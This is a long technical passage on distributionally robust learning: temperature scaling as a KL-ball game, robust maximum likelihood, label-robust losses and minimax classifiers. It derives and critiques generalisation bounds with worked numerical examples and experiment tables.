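The usual way to choose the temperature is to minimise log loss on a fresh set of labelled examples. This is the earlier game with moment constraints, with $\log\hat p(y\mid x)$ as its only feature. The logistic formula $e^{\theta\cdot\phi}$ then becomes $\hat p^{\,\theta}$, and the adversary must reproduce the average log probability that the classifier gave to the recorded labels. If a classifier always gives its favoured label 90%, the fitted temperature is 2 when it is right 75% of the time and below 1 when it is right 95% of the time. A KL ball never leads to a temperature below 1, because the adversary can always choose its centre, and sharpening the distribution would lower the entropy.

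Using the same radius at every input can produce different temperatures. At a radius of 0.0923, the temperature is 1.85 for a nominal distribution of $(0.99, 0.01)$ and 2 for $(0.9, 0.1)$. For $(0.6, 0.4)$ it is infinite, since the uniform distribution is only 0.020 nats away. A single temperature is optimal when the inputs have fixed frequencies and the adversary has one budget for the average divergence across them, because the same multiplier $\beta$ on the divergence then applies at every input.

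For text, the solution also depends on what counts as the label. If the label is a whole response, the optimal answer raises each response's probability to a power and renormalises. Normalising over all possible responses is intractable, so language models usually temper one token at a time. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token example in which raising the temperature this way can lower the entropy of the pair. Token-by-token tempering therefore doesn't solve the game for a ball around the distribution of responses.

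### Labels that have never occurred

Raising zero to a positive power gives zero, so a label with a nominal probability of zero still has probability zero after tempering. The adversary can't give such a label positive probability either, because $\mathrm{KL}(p\|\hat p)$ would then be infinite. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) states this as a general property of KL balls defined in this direction.

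Suppose ten records at the same input contain label A nine times, label B once and label C never. With $\hat p=(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ and a radius of 0.0923, the optimal answer is $(0.75, 0.25, 0)$. If C ever occurs, the loss is infinite. The guarantee assumes that C cannot occur, but ten records are weak evidence for that.

Swapping the arguments gives the constraint $\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\|p)\le\rho$. Now the adversary may give weight to C, but it can't reduce A or B to zero. This constraint has a natural interpretation when $\hat p$ is a list of observed frequencies. The average log-likelihood of the data under $p$ is

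$$\sum_y\hat p(y)\log p(y)=-H(\hat p)-\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\|p),$$

so the limit on the divergence is a lower limit on the likelihood. An earlier review, also called *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), credits Wang and colleagues with using this set, under the name Burg entropy, to collect all distributions that make the observed data likely enough.

With ten records and a radius of 0.0923, the set contains every distribution under which the data are at least 40% as likely as under $\hat p$. The distribution in this set with the largest entropy is about $(0.76, 0.18, 0.06)$, so the predictor gives the unseen label a probability of 6%. The choice of direction matters less for neural networks, because the exponential formula gives every label some probability.

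Another way to protect against unseen labels is to measure distance with a norm. In *An Axiomatic Analysis of Distributionally Robust Optimization with q-Norm Ambiguity Sets*, Izunaga, Kurihara and colleagues (2025) let the adversary choose any distribution whose vector of differences from the observed frequencies has a $q$-norm of at most $\varepsilon$. For $q=2$ this is Euclidean distance. They prove that the optimal answer gives every label positive probability for every $q$. This is because entropy has infinite slope at zero, so moving a little probability to an unseen label adds a lot of entropy relative to the added distance.

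For observed frequencies of $(0, 0.15, 0.15, 0.30, 0.40)$ and a Euclidean radius of 0.2, the optimal answer is $(0.134, 0.179, 0.179, 0.233, 0.274)$. Tempering with a power of one half would give $(0, 0.198, 0.198, 0.280, 0.324)$. Laplace smoothing, the standard remedy for zero counts, adds the same constant to every count, which shrinks all gaps between frequencies by the same factor. The Euclidean ball instead shrinks the gap between the unseen label and the rarest observed labels to 30% of its original size, and the gap between the two most common labels to 41%.

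Other norms can erase gaps between label probabilities. With $q=1$, the adversary can move a fixed amount of probability, and entropy rises fastest if it takes from the most common labels and gives to the least common. At $\varepsilon=0.3$ it can move 0.15, which turns $(0, 0.07, 0.465, 0.465)$ into $(0.11, 0.11, 0.39, 0.39)$. The predictor then assigns the same probability to a label seen 7% of the time and one never seen. Izunaga and colleagues prove that for $q$ strictly between 1 and infinity, the order of the frequencies is preserved unless the radius is so large that the answer is uniform. These results concern a single list of frequencies, and their numerical examples illustrate the properties but don't test predictions on new data.

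### Robust maximum likelihood

In practice, the predictor usually comes from a restricted family, and the adversary may also change how often each input occurs. *Distributionally Robust Parametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) lets the adversary change both the label probabilities and the input frequencies. Maximum likelihood here means ordinary training on log loss. The method covers logistic regression and related models such as Poisson regression, which predicts counts.

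Suppose the training inputs take $C$ distinct values $x_1,\dots,x_C$, and $x_c$ occurs $N_c$ times among $N$ examples. The nominal distribution gives $x_c$ its sample frequency $N_c/N$. For the nominal label probabilities at $x_c$, the modeller can use either the observed label frequencies or the probabilities from an ordinary fitted model. Both the nominal label distributions and the adversary's must belong to the same exponential family as the model, which is why Nguyen and colleagues call the set parametric. With two labels, this restriction hardly matters, because the family contains every distribution that gives both labels positive probability. With counts modelled as Poisson, the adversary can change the average count, but the distribution must stay Poisson.

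Training on either nominal distribution without an adversary gives the ordinary maximum likelihood estimate, so the method reduces to ordinary training when all radii are zero.

The adversary chooses a distribution $Q$ subject to two kinds of limit:

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(Q(\cdot\mid x_c)\,\|\,\hat p(\cdot\mid x_c)\bigr)\le\rho_c\ \text{ for every } c,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q_X\|\hat P_X)+\sum_{c}Q_X(x_c)\,\rho_c\le\varepsilon .$$

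Here $Q_X$ and $\hat P_X$ are the distributions of the inputs alone. Each $\rho_c$ limits the change in label probabilities at one input, and $\varepsilon$ is the adversary's total budget. If every $\rho_c$ equals $\rho$, the adversary has $\varepsilon-\rho$ left for reweighting the inputs. If every $\rho_c$ is zero and no input repeats, the adversary can only reweight the training examples, as in the last section.

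A single ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the joint distribution of inputs and labels would be too permissive, although it would be simpler than a separate limit at each input. Joint divergence is the divergence of the inputs plus the average divergence of the labels, so the adversary could use all the allowed divergence on the labels at one input. Suppose 100 inputs are equally common, each has nominal label probabilities of $(0.9, 0.1)$, and the joint radius is 0.01. Without changing the input frequencies, the adversary can create a divergence of 1 nat at one input, enough to raise the rarer label's probability there to 69%. A separate limit of 0.01 at each input would cap it at 14.5%.

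Nguyen and colleagues prove that the joint ball is the union of their sets over all choices of the $\rho_c$, and conclude that the joint ball may be too conservative. Their comparison keeps $\varepsilon$ fixed, but a modeller could also make the joint ball less conservative by shrinking it. The more convincing advantage of separate radii is that they can be smaller at inputs where the data are more informative about the labels.

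### Solving it for logistic regression

The adversary's problem splits into two layers. At each input, it picks the worst labels within the radius $\rho_c$. The dual from the last section applies again, with labels in place of examples, so the worst expected loss at $x_c$ for a model $q_w$ is

$$t_c(w)=\inf_{\gamma>0}\Bigl\{\gamma\rho_c+\gamma\log\sum_y\hat p(y\mid x_c)\,q_w(y\mid x_c)^{-1/\gamma}\Bigr\}.$$

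The adversary then reweights the inputs according to these losses. Minimising over one of the auxiliary variables in Nguyen and colleagues' formula leaves

$$\min_w\ \inf_{\beta>0}\ \Bigl\{\beta\varepsilon+\beta\log\sum_{c}\frac{N_c}{N}\,e^{\,t_c(w)/\beta-\rho_c}\Bigr\}.$$

As with the ball over examples, the problem is convex for logistic regression, so standard solvers can handle it. Each instance in the paper's experiments took less than three seconds to solve.

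Suppose there are two labels, and let $s$ be the model's score in favour of the more common one, which has a nominal probability of 0.9 and a radius of 0.0923. If $s$ is positive, the adversary lowers that label's probability to 0.75, which adds $0.15\,s$ to the expected loss. If $s$ is negative, the adversary raises it to 0.997, which adds $0.097\,|s|$. Label uncertainty therefore penalizes the size of the score at each input, whereas slack in the moment constraints penalized the weights. If the model can choose $s$ freely, the best score is $\ln 3$, which corresponds to the tempered probability of 0.75.

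Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the estimator is consistent, meaning it converges to the true weights as the sample grows. The proof assumes that the model is correct, there are finitely many possible inputs, the nominal label distributions converge to the true ones, and the radii shrink to zero.

They recommend setting $\rho_c=a/N_c$, which leaves one constant $a$ to tune instead of $C$ radii. The radius scales as $1/N_c$ because the error in an estimated frequency shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N_c}$ and KL divergence is roughly quadratic in small errors. For two labels, 95% coverage at one input requires $a=1.92$, the same constant as in the last section's shrinking radius. With that value of $a$, the radius of 0.0923 used above corresponds to about 21 observations.

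The rule is less helpful if the features are continuous, because each input then usually occurs once. All the radii are then equal, and a value of 1.92 would be far too large to be useful. The rule also suits observed frequencies better than a nominal distribution taken from a trained model, because the model's error at one input depends on data from all the others. Tuning $a$ on validation data avoids some of this difficulty but gives up the coverage. The method also doesn't protect against measurement errors in the features, because KL balls can't introduce new inputs.

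### What happened in the experiments

Nguyen and colleagues first tested the method on simulated Poisson regression, with ten features and 100 possible inputs. They drew samples of 50, 100 or 500 examples and measured the average KL divergence between the true label distributions and the fitted ones. The table compares the robust method with plain maximum likelihood and with L1 and L2 penalties, over 100 simulations. The last column gives the average divergence in the worst 5% of simulations.

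| Sample size | Change against plain | Against L1 | Against L2 | Worst 5%, plain and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −69.8% | −22.6% | −15.0% | 0.491, 0.055 |
| 100 | −52.7% | −19.9% | −10.0% | 0.165, 0.052 |
| 500 | −22.3% | −13.2% | −5.6% | 0.025, 0.017 |

With little data, the robust method greatly improves on plain maximum likelihood, but an ordinary penalty achieves most of the same gain. The comparison with penalties probably favours the robust method. In every simulation, Nguyen and colleagues chose each method's settings to minimise the divergence from the truth, which nobody could do in practice. The robust method had two settings with 20 candidate values each, so they could choose the best of up to 400 fits for it, but of only 20 for each penalty.

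They also varied only the label radii, keeping the total budget at 1. A well-chosen constant $a$ reduced the divergence by 17.7% with 50 examples, 10.6% with 100 and 1.8% with 500. This suggests that the label radii account for only part of the improvement in the table, although the two comparisons have different baselines.

The second experiment used logistic regression on eight public datasets from the UCI repository, with settings chosen on validation data. The table gives each method's area under the curve (AUC) and accuracy as percentages, averaged over 100 random splits. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

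| Dataset | Robust | L1 | L2 | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| australian | 92.74 / 85.75 | 92.73 / 85.52 | 92.71 / 85.60 | 92.61 / 85.72 |
| banknote | 98.46 / 94.31 | 98.43 / 94.16 | 98.45 / 94.35 | 98.45 / 94.32 |
| climate | 94.30 / 95.04 | 94.85 / 94.85 | 94.13 / 94.83 | 82.76 / 93.89 |
| german | 75.75 / 73.86 | 75.74 / 73.82 | 75.74 / 73.70 | 75.67 / 74.05 |
| haberman | 66.86 / 73.83 | 69.19 / 73.20 | 68.17 / 73.18 | 67.20 / 73.80 |
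| housing | 76.24 / 91.65 | 75.37 / 92.68 | 75.57 / 92.65 | 75.73 / 91.70 |
| ILPD | 74.01 / 71.11 | 73.56 / 71.68 | 73.77 / 71.79 | 73.66 / 71.07 |
| mammographic | 87.73 / 81.00 | 87.70 / 80.99 | 87.68 / 80.94 | 87.71 / 81.20 |

The robust method had the highest AUC on six datasets, once in a tie, but never led by more than about half a point. It had the highest accuracy on three. Its only large gain over plain maximum likelihood was on the climate dataset, where AUC rose from 82.76% to 94.30%. The L1 penalty did slightly better on that dataset.

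With the label radii set to zero, so that the adversary could only reweight examples, the method stayed within 0.01 points of plain maximum likelihood on every dataset. So on these datasets, any gain or loss from the robust method came from letting the adversary change the labels. However, the method optimises worst-case log loss, while AUC depends only on how the model ranks the examples and accuracy only on which side of 50% each probability falls. A test of worst-case log loss would have been more informative about the method's main purpose.

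### Log loss as a worst case over labels

So far the game has taken log loss as given and let an adversary change the labels. Zhu, Ying and Yang (2021), in *Label Distributionally Robust Losses for Multi-class Classification*, start from a simpler loss and obtain log loss as the result. Let $f_k$ be the model's score for label $k$, and let $y$ be the recorded label. The gap $f_k-f_y$ is the amount by which label $k$ outscores the recorded one. An adversary spreads weight $p$ over the labels to make the average gap large, and pays a price $\lambda$ for divergence from the uniform distribution $u$:

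$$\max_p\ \Bigl\{\sum_k p_k\,(f_k-f_y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|u)\Bigr\}=\lambda\log\Bigl(\frac1K\sum_k e^{(f_k-f_y)/\lambda}\Bigr).$$

At $\lambda=1$, the right-hand side is the ordinary log loss minus the constant $\log K$. The adversary's best reply is proportional to $e^{f_k}$, so it gives each label the model's own probability. Training a classifier on log loss therefore already solves a problem of this kind. This training doesn't guarantee protection against changed labels, though, because the adversary maximises a gap between scores rather than the expected log loss.

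Other values of $\lambda$ give other known losses. Suppose the scores are $(2, 0, -1)$ and the recorded label is the second. At $\lambda=0$ the adversary puts all its weight on the highest score, and the loss is 2. Adding a margin to this version gives the multiclass support vector machine loss. At $\lambda=1$ the loss is $2.17-1.10=1.07$. At $\lambda=10$ it is 0.41, and as $\lambda$ goes to infinity it approaches the average gap, 0.33.

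A large $\lambda$ makes training less sensitive to wrong labels. For each example, the loss gradient with respect to the score of the recorded label has size $1-p_y$. At $\lambda=1$, this is 0.99 for an example whose recorded label has probability 0.01, and 0.1 for one whose recorded label has probability 0.9. As $\lambda$ grows, $p$ approaches uniform and these gradients become equal in size, so a mislabelled example ends up with no more influence than any other. This tolerance to noise comes from weakening the adversary, whereas in the last section, strengthening an adversary over examples made outliers more influential.

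Apart from a constant, the loss is $\lambda$ times the log loss computed after dividing the scores by $\lambda$, so a model that can rescale its scores freely can undo any change in $\lambda$. Zhu and colleagues therefore normalise the scores in their experiments so that $\lambda$ has its intended effect. They also propose an adaptive version in which each example has its own $\lambda$, which is lowered when the adversary's weights are concentrated on a few labels and kept high when they are spread out. On a small speech dataset called Vowel, the mislabelled examples had a higher $\lambda$ on average than the correctly labelled ones, as intended.

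Zhu and colleagues compared 15 losses on seven datasets, each with clean labels and with six kinds of added label noise. On ordinary accuracy, the adaptive version had an average rank of 2.2, the version with the same $\lambda$ for all examples 2.4, and log loss 4.7. The mean absolute error, which is noise-tolerant in theory, came last at 14.7, probably because it trains slowly. Zhu and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ over three values, while plain log loss had no corresponding setting, so part of the difference may come from the tuning. On web images with naturally noisy labels, the adaptive version reached 69.9% accuracy, the fixed-$\lambda$ version 69.0%, and the next best loss 67.5%. Under the training set-up of an earlier paper, the adaptive version beat that paper's own loss by 0.4 points.

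## What does the value of the game guarantee on new data?

Training produces a set of weights and the value of the game. Under the right conditions, this value is an upper limit on the expected loss on new data, and finding it doesn't require a separate test set. Ordinary training instead gives the average loss on the sample, which is usually lower than the expected loss on new data because training fits the weights to that same sample.

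The argument is short. Suppose the true distribution of inputs and labels lies in the ambiguity set $\mathcal U$. The adversary could then have chosen it. No member of the set can cause the optimal predictor $q^*$ an expected loss above the value $V$, so

$$\mathbb E_{\text{true}}\bigl[-\log q^*(y\mid x)\bigr]\ \le\ \max_{p\in\mathcal U}\ \mathbb E_p\bigl[-\log q^*(y\mid x)\bigr]\ =\ V .$$

Mazuelas and colleagues state this as a corollary of the maximum entropy theorem.

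The guarantee requires the set to contain the true distribution, which nobody can check directly. For a set defined by moment constraints, the training examples must be independent draws from the distribution that will produce the new data, and the true average of every feature must differ from its sample average by no more than the slack. No other constraint may exclude the true distribution, as fixing the inputs to those in the sample does.

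### Setting the slack

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. Let $\tau_j$ be the sample average of feature $j$, $\mu_j$ its true average, and $d_j$ the difference between the largest and smallest values the feature can take. With $n$ independent examples,

$$\Pr\bigl(|\tau_j-\mu_j|\ge\lambda_j\bigr)\ \le\ 2\,e^{-2n\lambda_j^2/d_j^2}.$$

With $m$ features, we can allow each one a failure probability of $\delta/m$. The probability that any of them fails is then at most the sum, $\delta$. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta/m$ and solving for the slack gives the formula that Mazuelas and colleagues use:

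$$\lambda_j=d_j\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

With this slack, all the true averages lie within their intervals with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the earlier example, the input and label are each $1$ or $-1$, and the only feature is their product $xy$, so $m=1$ and $d=2$. The table shows the slack for 95% confidence and the resulting value if the sample average is 0.6 each time.

| Examples | Slack | Value (nats) |
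|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.384 | 0.670 |
| 185 | 0.200 | 0.611 |
| 1,000 | 0.086 | 0.554 |
| 10,000 | 0.027 | 0.519 |
| 100,000 | 0.009 | 0.506 |

Halving the slack takes four times as many examples. As the slack shrinks, the value approaches 0.500 nats, which is what it would be if the true average were known to be 0.6.

The slack grows slowly with the number of features, because that number appears inside a logarithm. With 60,000 digit images and 7,840 pixel-and-label features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the slack is 0.0103, compared with 0.0055 for a single feature. But the training penalty sums slack times weight over all the features, so the value of the game can still be far above the loss on the sample.

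The confidence level describes the procedure, not the particular sample. If many people each drew their own training sample and solved the game, the bound would fail for at most 5% of them, and those people would have no way of knowing that it had failed.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance a feature could have, so it gives rare features more slack than they need. *Minimax risk classifiers with 0-1 loss* also gives a formula based on the variance in the sample. Suppose one of 2,000 features equals 1 in 1% of 10,000 emails and 0 in the rest. The variance formula gives it a slack of 0.015, compared with 0.024 from Hoeffding's inequality.

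Both formulas assume that the modeller chose the features before seeing the sample. If an algorithm picks features from a larger family because they separate the recorded labels well, the slack has to cover every feature it could have picked. For this case, the same paper gives a third formula based on the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its features can fit random noise.

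### From the sample's inputs to new ones

For log loss, we can write down exactly what the guarantee misses when the inputs are fixed to those in the sample, as they are in regularised logistic regression. The expected loss of $q_\theta$ on new data is

$$\mathbb E_{\text{true}}\log Z(\theta,x)-\theta\cdot\mu ,$$

where $Z(\theta,x)$ is the normalising sum in the logistic formula. The slack accounts for the difference between $\mu$ and $\tau$ in the second term. Nothing accounts for the difference in the first term, where the value uses the average of $\log Z$ over the training inputs instead of the true average.

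In the ten-email example with the single feature "contains *invoice* and is spam" and no slack, half of the emails contain the word, and the value is 0.597 nats. $\log Z$ is 1.609 for emails with the word and 0.693 for the others. Suppose 60% of new emails contain the word, while the feature's true average is 0.4, as in the sample. The moment constraint then holds exactly, but the expected loss rises to 0.688 nats because more emails have the larger $\log Z$.

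One remedy is to use the earlier version of the game, in which the adversary also chooses the inputs, so the maximum of $\log Z$ replaces its average. The guarantee then covers new inputs, but the value is usually higher. In the $\pm1$ example the value stays the same because $\log Z$ is the same at both inputs, so the values in the table above already apply to new inputs.

In larger problems, implementations usually check only the training inputs. For classifiers that minimise the worst-case error rate, *Minimax risk classifiers with 0-1 loss* proves that this approximation adds an error that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt n$, but the constant is very large. With two labels, 100 features and 10,000 inputs, the formula adds more than 5 to the bound, even though an error rate can't exceed 1. Even the smallest possible addition stays above 0.01 until there are about 6.6 billion inputs. The paper's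 experiments suggest that the approximation works much better than this, but results on particular datasets don't guarantee it.

When unlabelled inputs are plentiful, an easier option is to average $\log Z(\theta,x)$ over a large collection of them, since the function doesn't involve the recorded label. Mazuelas and colleagues mention that the fixed input distribution could come from such a collection. This still leaves some estimation error, but much less than a small labelled sample does.

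### When the set misses the truth

Suppose the slack turns out to be too small for some features. To see what happens, leave the difference in inputs aside, or let the adversary choose the inputs. Compared with the expected loss on new data, the value has $\tau$ in place of $\mu$ and an added penalty of $\sum_j\lambda_j|\theta_j|$. Therefore

$$\text{expected loss}\ \le\ V+\sum_j\bigl(|\mu_j-\tau_j|-\lambda_j\bigr)\,|\theta_j| .$$

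*Minimax risk classifiers with 0-1 loss* proves the corresponding inequality for the error rate. Each feature adds to the bound the amount by which its error exceeds the slack, multiplied by the size of its weight.

In the $\pm1$ example with a slack of 0.2, the set covers true averages from 0.4 to 0.8, the weight is 0.424 and the value is 0.611 nats. If the true average is 0.3, the moment error is 0.3, which exceeds the slack by 0.1. The bound rises to $0.611+0.1\times0.424=0.653$ nats, which equals the expected loss. If the true average is 0.9, the bound is again 0.653, but the expected loss is only 0.399, because the sample average was too low and an error in that direction does not raise the loss.

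So the guarantee weakens gradually when the premise fails. A feature with zero weight can't hurt the predictor, however badly the sample misrepresents its average. Errors smaller than the slack on some features also offset errors larger than the slack on others. Covering all $m$ averages is therefore sufficient for the bound, but not necessary.

A KL ball has a similar property. The identity behind its one-variable dual implies that, for any distribution $Q$, the expected loss is at most the worst case in the ball plus $\beta\,(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\hat P)-\rho)$, where $\beta$ is the optimal dual variable. With a nominal distribution of $(0.9,0.1)$ and a radius of 0.0923, the tempered answer was $(0.75,0.25)$, $\beta$ was 1 and the guaranteed loss was 0.562 nats. If the true distribution is $(0.6,0.4)$, its divergence from the nominal one is 0.311, so the bound is 0.781 nats, and the actual expected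 loss is 0.727 nats.

This is less helpful for a ball around the training sample, because the divergence is infinite for any distribution that can produce unseen inputs. Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez (2020), in *Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees*, note that sets based on KL and related divergences, or on moment constraints without slack, give bounds on the true loss only asymptotically. The confidence limit from the earlier radius of $1.92/n$ is also approximate and applies only to one fixed model.

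### Coverage or cross-validation?

Slack chosen for coverage has to be large enough for every possible distribution and for all features at once, so it is often much larger than the actual error. With 185 examples and a true average of 0.6, the standard error of the average of $xy$ is 0.059, less than a third of the 0.2 slack.

Most practitioners choose the penalty by cross-validation instead. They train with several amounts of slack on part of the sample and keep whichever gives the lowest loss on the rest. This tends to select a smaller slack and often gives better predictions. But the value is no longer a 95% bound, because the slack wasn't chosen to cover the error in the averages.

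The inequality for a set that misses the truth offers a way out. Let $\lambda^{\text{cov}}$ be the slack that gives 95% coverage and $\lambda$ the slack used in training. With probability at least 95%,

$$\text{expected loss}\ \le\ V(\lambda)+\sum_j\bigl(\lambda^{\text{cov}}_j-\lambda_j\bigr)\,|\theta_j| .$$

The coverage event concerns only the feature averages, so when it occurs, the bound holds for all weights simultaneously, including any that cross-validation selects. The features must still be fixed in advance, and the bound must still account for new inputs in one of the ways described above.

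The next table applies this to the $\pm1$ example with a coverage slack of 0.2. The last column shows how well each predictor does if the true average equals the sample average of 0.6.

| Slack in training | Value | 95% bound | Loss at a true average of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.639 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.617 | 0.507 |
| 0.2 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.526 |
| 0.3 | 0.647 | 0.616 | 0.555 |

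Training with the coverage slack necessarily gives the lowest bound, but halving the slack raises the bound by only 0.006 nats and lowers the loss by 0.019 if the sample is accurate. It therefore seems sensible to use one slack for training and another for the guarantee, as *Minimax risk classifiers with 0-1 loss* recommends. The paper compares this with online learning, where learning rates with proven guarantees routinely do worse than more aggressive ones.

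A theorem in the same paper gives some guidance on how the training slack should change with the sample size $n$. The error rate converges to the lowest achievable one if the slack shrinks to zero more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ and the list of features grows richer in a suitable way. Like the consistency of robust maximum likelihood, this result concerns the limit and gives no bound for a particular sample.

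An alternative is to use a held-out test set. In the example, the value exceeds the loss on the sample by 0.085 nats. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the losses on 185 fresh test examples would give a similar one-sided margin of 0.076, but the game doesn't need the extra examples. With thousands of features and large weights, the test set is likely to give the smaller margin, because its margin doesn't grow with the number of features.

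### How far from the best achievable?

The bounds so far put a ceiling on the loss. A different type of result compares the learned predictor with the one we would get from unlimited data. Let $V_\infty$ be the value of the game when the adversary must match the true averages exactly, and let $\theta_\infty$ be the corresponding weights. For slack with coverage $1-\delta$, Mazuelas and colleagues prove that

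$$\text{expected loss}\ \le\ V_\infty+2\,\max_j\lambda_j\,\sum_j|\theta_{\infty,j}|$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the true average in the $\pm1$ example is 0.6 and there are 10,000 examples, this gives $0.500+2\times0.027\times0.693=0.538$ nats. The excess shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The bound is useless, however, if the exact game has no finite optimal weights, as can happen when the features separate the labels perfectly.

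Farnia and Tse keep the inputs fixed in training and measure excess worst-case risk instead. Imagine the ambiguity set centred on the true distribution, with the true input frequencies and the same slack. The excess is the learned predictor's worst-case loss over that set minus the smallest worst-case loss any predictor could achieve. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is at most

$$\frac{4BLM}{\varepsilon\sqrt n}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{9\ln(4/\delta)}{8}}\right).$$

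Here $B$ is the maximum Euclidean length of an input, $L$ is the maximum size of the number that encodes the label, and $M$ is the largest possible entropy. The slack $\varepsilon$ limits the distance between the feature averages in a suitable norm. The theorem covers labels encoded by a single number, so under log loss it applies to two classes, with $M=\ln 2$.

The slack appears in the denominator because it limits the size of the weights. As we saw, the slack times the size of the weights can't exceed the maximum entropy, so halving the slack allows weights twice as large, which magnify any error in the sample.

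In the $\pm1$ example, $B$ and $L$ are both 1. With a slack of 0.2 and 95% confidence, the bound is 3.3 nats at 185 examples and 0.45 at 10,000. It falls to 0.1 only at about 200,000. Always predicting 0.5 guarantees a loss of at most 0.693 nats, so the first two figures are hardly informative.

*Minimax risk classifiers with 0-1 loss* also criticizes the rate. If the slack shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, as coverage allows, the two factors cancel and the bound stays constant, at 3.3 nats in the example. The objection is fair if the aim is to track the sampling error, but Farnia and Tse's theorem still justifies training on the sample's inputs when the slack is fixed. The theorem also doesn't require the exact game to have finite weights.

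### How tight are the bounds in practice?

An upper bound is more informative alongside a lower one. The lower bound is the learned predictor's expected loss under the distribution in the set that minimises that loss. In the $\pm1$ example with a slack of 0.2, this distribution has an average of 0.8, so the expected loss lies between 0.441 and 0.611 nats with 95% confidence. In general, finding the lower bound requires solving another linear optimisation problem after training.

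Mazuelas and colleagues tested both bounds for log loss on the Adult, Pulsar and Thyroid datasets, using 50 random training samples for each sample size and 1,000 test examples. They report that the bounds were tight every time. But they set the slack to $0.25/\sqrt n$ for every feature, whereas Hoeffding's inequality requires $1.36/\sqrt n$ to cover even one feature's true average with 95% probability. If a feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, their interval contains its true average in only about 38% of samples. They also chose the features by fitting small decision trees to the training data. The results are therefore good evidence that the value can predict the loss on those datasets, but they don't test the guarantee.

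More recent measurements cover the error rate rather than log loss. *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* reports both the classification error and the worst-case error rate from training. Its image datasets use features from the neural network ResNet18.

| Dataset | Classes | Classification error | Worst-case error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| pulsar | 2 | 4% | 6% |
| house16 | 2 | 26% | 27% |
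| cats vs dogs | 2 | 1% | 21% |
| yearbook | 2 | 11% | 31% |
| dry_bean | 7 | 40% | 49% |
| mnist | 10 | 5% | 41% |
| cifar10 | 10 | 17% | 57% |
| cifar100 | 100 | 55% | 66% |

The worst-case rate was higher than the measured error on all eight datasets and on the paper's six others. On pulsar and house16, it was close enough to be a useful forecast. But it would tell someone deciding whether to deploy the cats-and-dogs classifier only that the classifier's error rate is at most 21%, when the actual rate is about 1%.

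Two things can cause such a gap. The slack adds a penalty, which more data would let us reduce. Even if the averages were exact, many distributions would share them, including some much harder to predict than the real one. Only more informative features, not more data, can remove this second part. The paper doesn't report the two parts separately.

The slack was 0.01 standard deviations per feature, again chosen without regard to coverage. With roughly 56,000 training images in MNIST, that is about 2.4 standard errors, so we would expect around 90 of the 5,120 true feature averages to lie outside their intervals. The bounds still held, which is consistent with the earlier inequality, in which small misses have little effect.

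### From log loss to error rate

People who use a classifier to make decisions often want to know how many mistakes it will make. A classifier that picks the most probable label makes a mistake only if the label that occurs had a probability of at most one half. Each mistake therefore costs at least $\ln 2=0.693$ nats, and since no loss is negative,

$$\text{error rate}\ \le\ \frac{\text{expected log loss}}{\ln 2}\ \le\ \frac{V}{\ln 2}.$$

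In the $\pm1$ example, the value of 0.611 nats guarantees an error rate of at most 88%. This is almost useless, since random guessing is wrong only half the time. The bound is tight only for a classifier that is certain when it is right and undecided when it is wrong. It guarantees an error rate below 5% only if the value is below 0.035 nats.

The ambiguity set gives a much better bound on the error rate. The predictor in the example always favours the label that equals the input, so its error rate is $(1-\mathbb E[xy])/2$. Every distribution in the set has $\mathbb E[xy]$ between 0.4 and 0.8, so the error rate is between 10% and 30%, with the same 95% confidence and no further assumptions. *Minimax risk classifiers with 0-1 loss* shows how to calculate such limits for any classification rule by solving two convex problems. We can thus train for log loss, which gives usable probabilities,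 and still bound the error rate directly.

### What an average leaves open

The guarantee covers the expected loss over all new data, but the loss at a single input can be higher. In the $\pm1$ example, the set includes a distribution in which the label always equals the input when $x=1$, but only 40% of the time when $x=-1$. The average of $xy$ is still 0.4. The predictor gives agreement a probability of 0.7 at both inputs, so its loss is 0.357 nats at $x=1$ and 0.865 at $x=-1$, where a coin toss would do better, at 0.693. The predictor's average loss is 0.611, as guaranteed.

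This is also a failure of calibration, the property that events given a probability of 70% occur about 70% of the time. If $x=-1$ stood for the patients of one hospital, an event predicted at 70% would occur in only 40% of them, and the constraints would allow this. Adding a feature that records the label within that group helps, because the adversary then has to roughly match the group's label frequency.

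Even so, small groups get little protection. The predicted and true averages of the new feature can each differ from the sample average by the slack, so they can differ from each other by twice the slack. Dividing this by the group's share of the data gives the allowed difference in label frequency within the group. With a slack of 0.01, the predicted and true frequencies can differ by up to 10 percentage points for a group that makes up 20% of the data, and by any amount for a group that makes up 2%.

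The guarantee no longer applies if an attacker alters the inputs, because the new inputs do not come from the distribution that produced the sample. Suppose the true average of $xy$ is 0.6, and someone flips the sign of every input without changing the labels. The average becomes $-0.6$, which is 1.2 away from the sample average. The predictor's expected loss is then 1.03 nats, although the value of the game is still 0.611.

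## What changes when the loss counts errors?

A spam filter must put each email in one of two folders, and its owner may care only about how often it chooses wrongly. Converting a log loss guarantee into an error rate gave a poor bound, so it is natural to use the 0–1 loss in the game from the start. This loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its expected value is the error rate. The adversary chooses from the same set as before.

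### An entropy for every loss

Entropy has so far meant the smallest expected log loss that a predictor can achieve when it knows the true distribution. The same definition works for any loss $L(y,a)$, where $a$ is the predictor's action:

$$H_L(p)=\min_a\ \sum_y p(y)\,L(y,a).$$

If 80% of emails are spam, the best action under 0–1 loss is to always answer "spam", so this generalised entropy is 0.2, or $1-\max_y p(y)$ in general. Under squared error it is the variance, which is 0.16 if spam counts as 1 and other email as 0.

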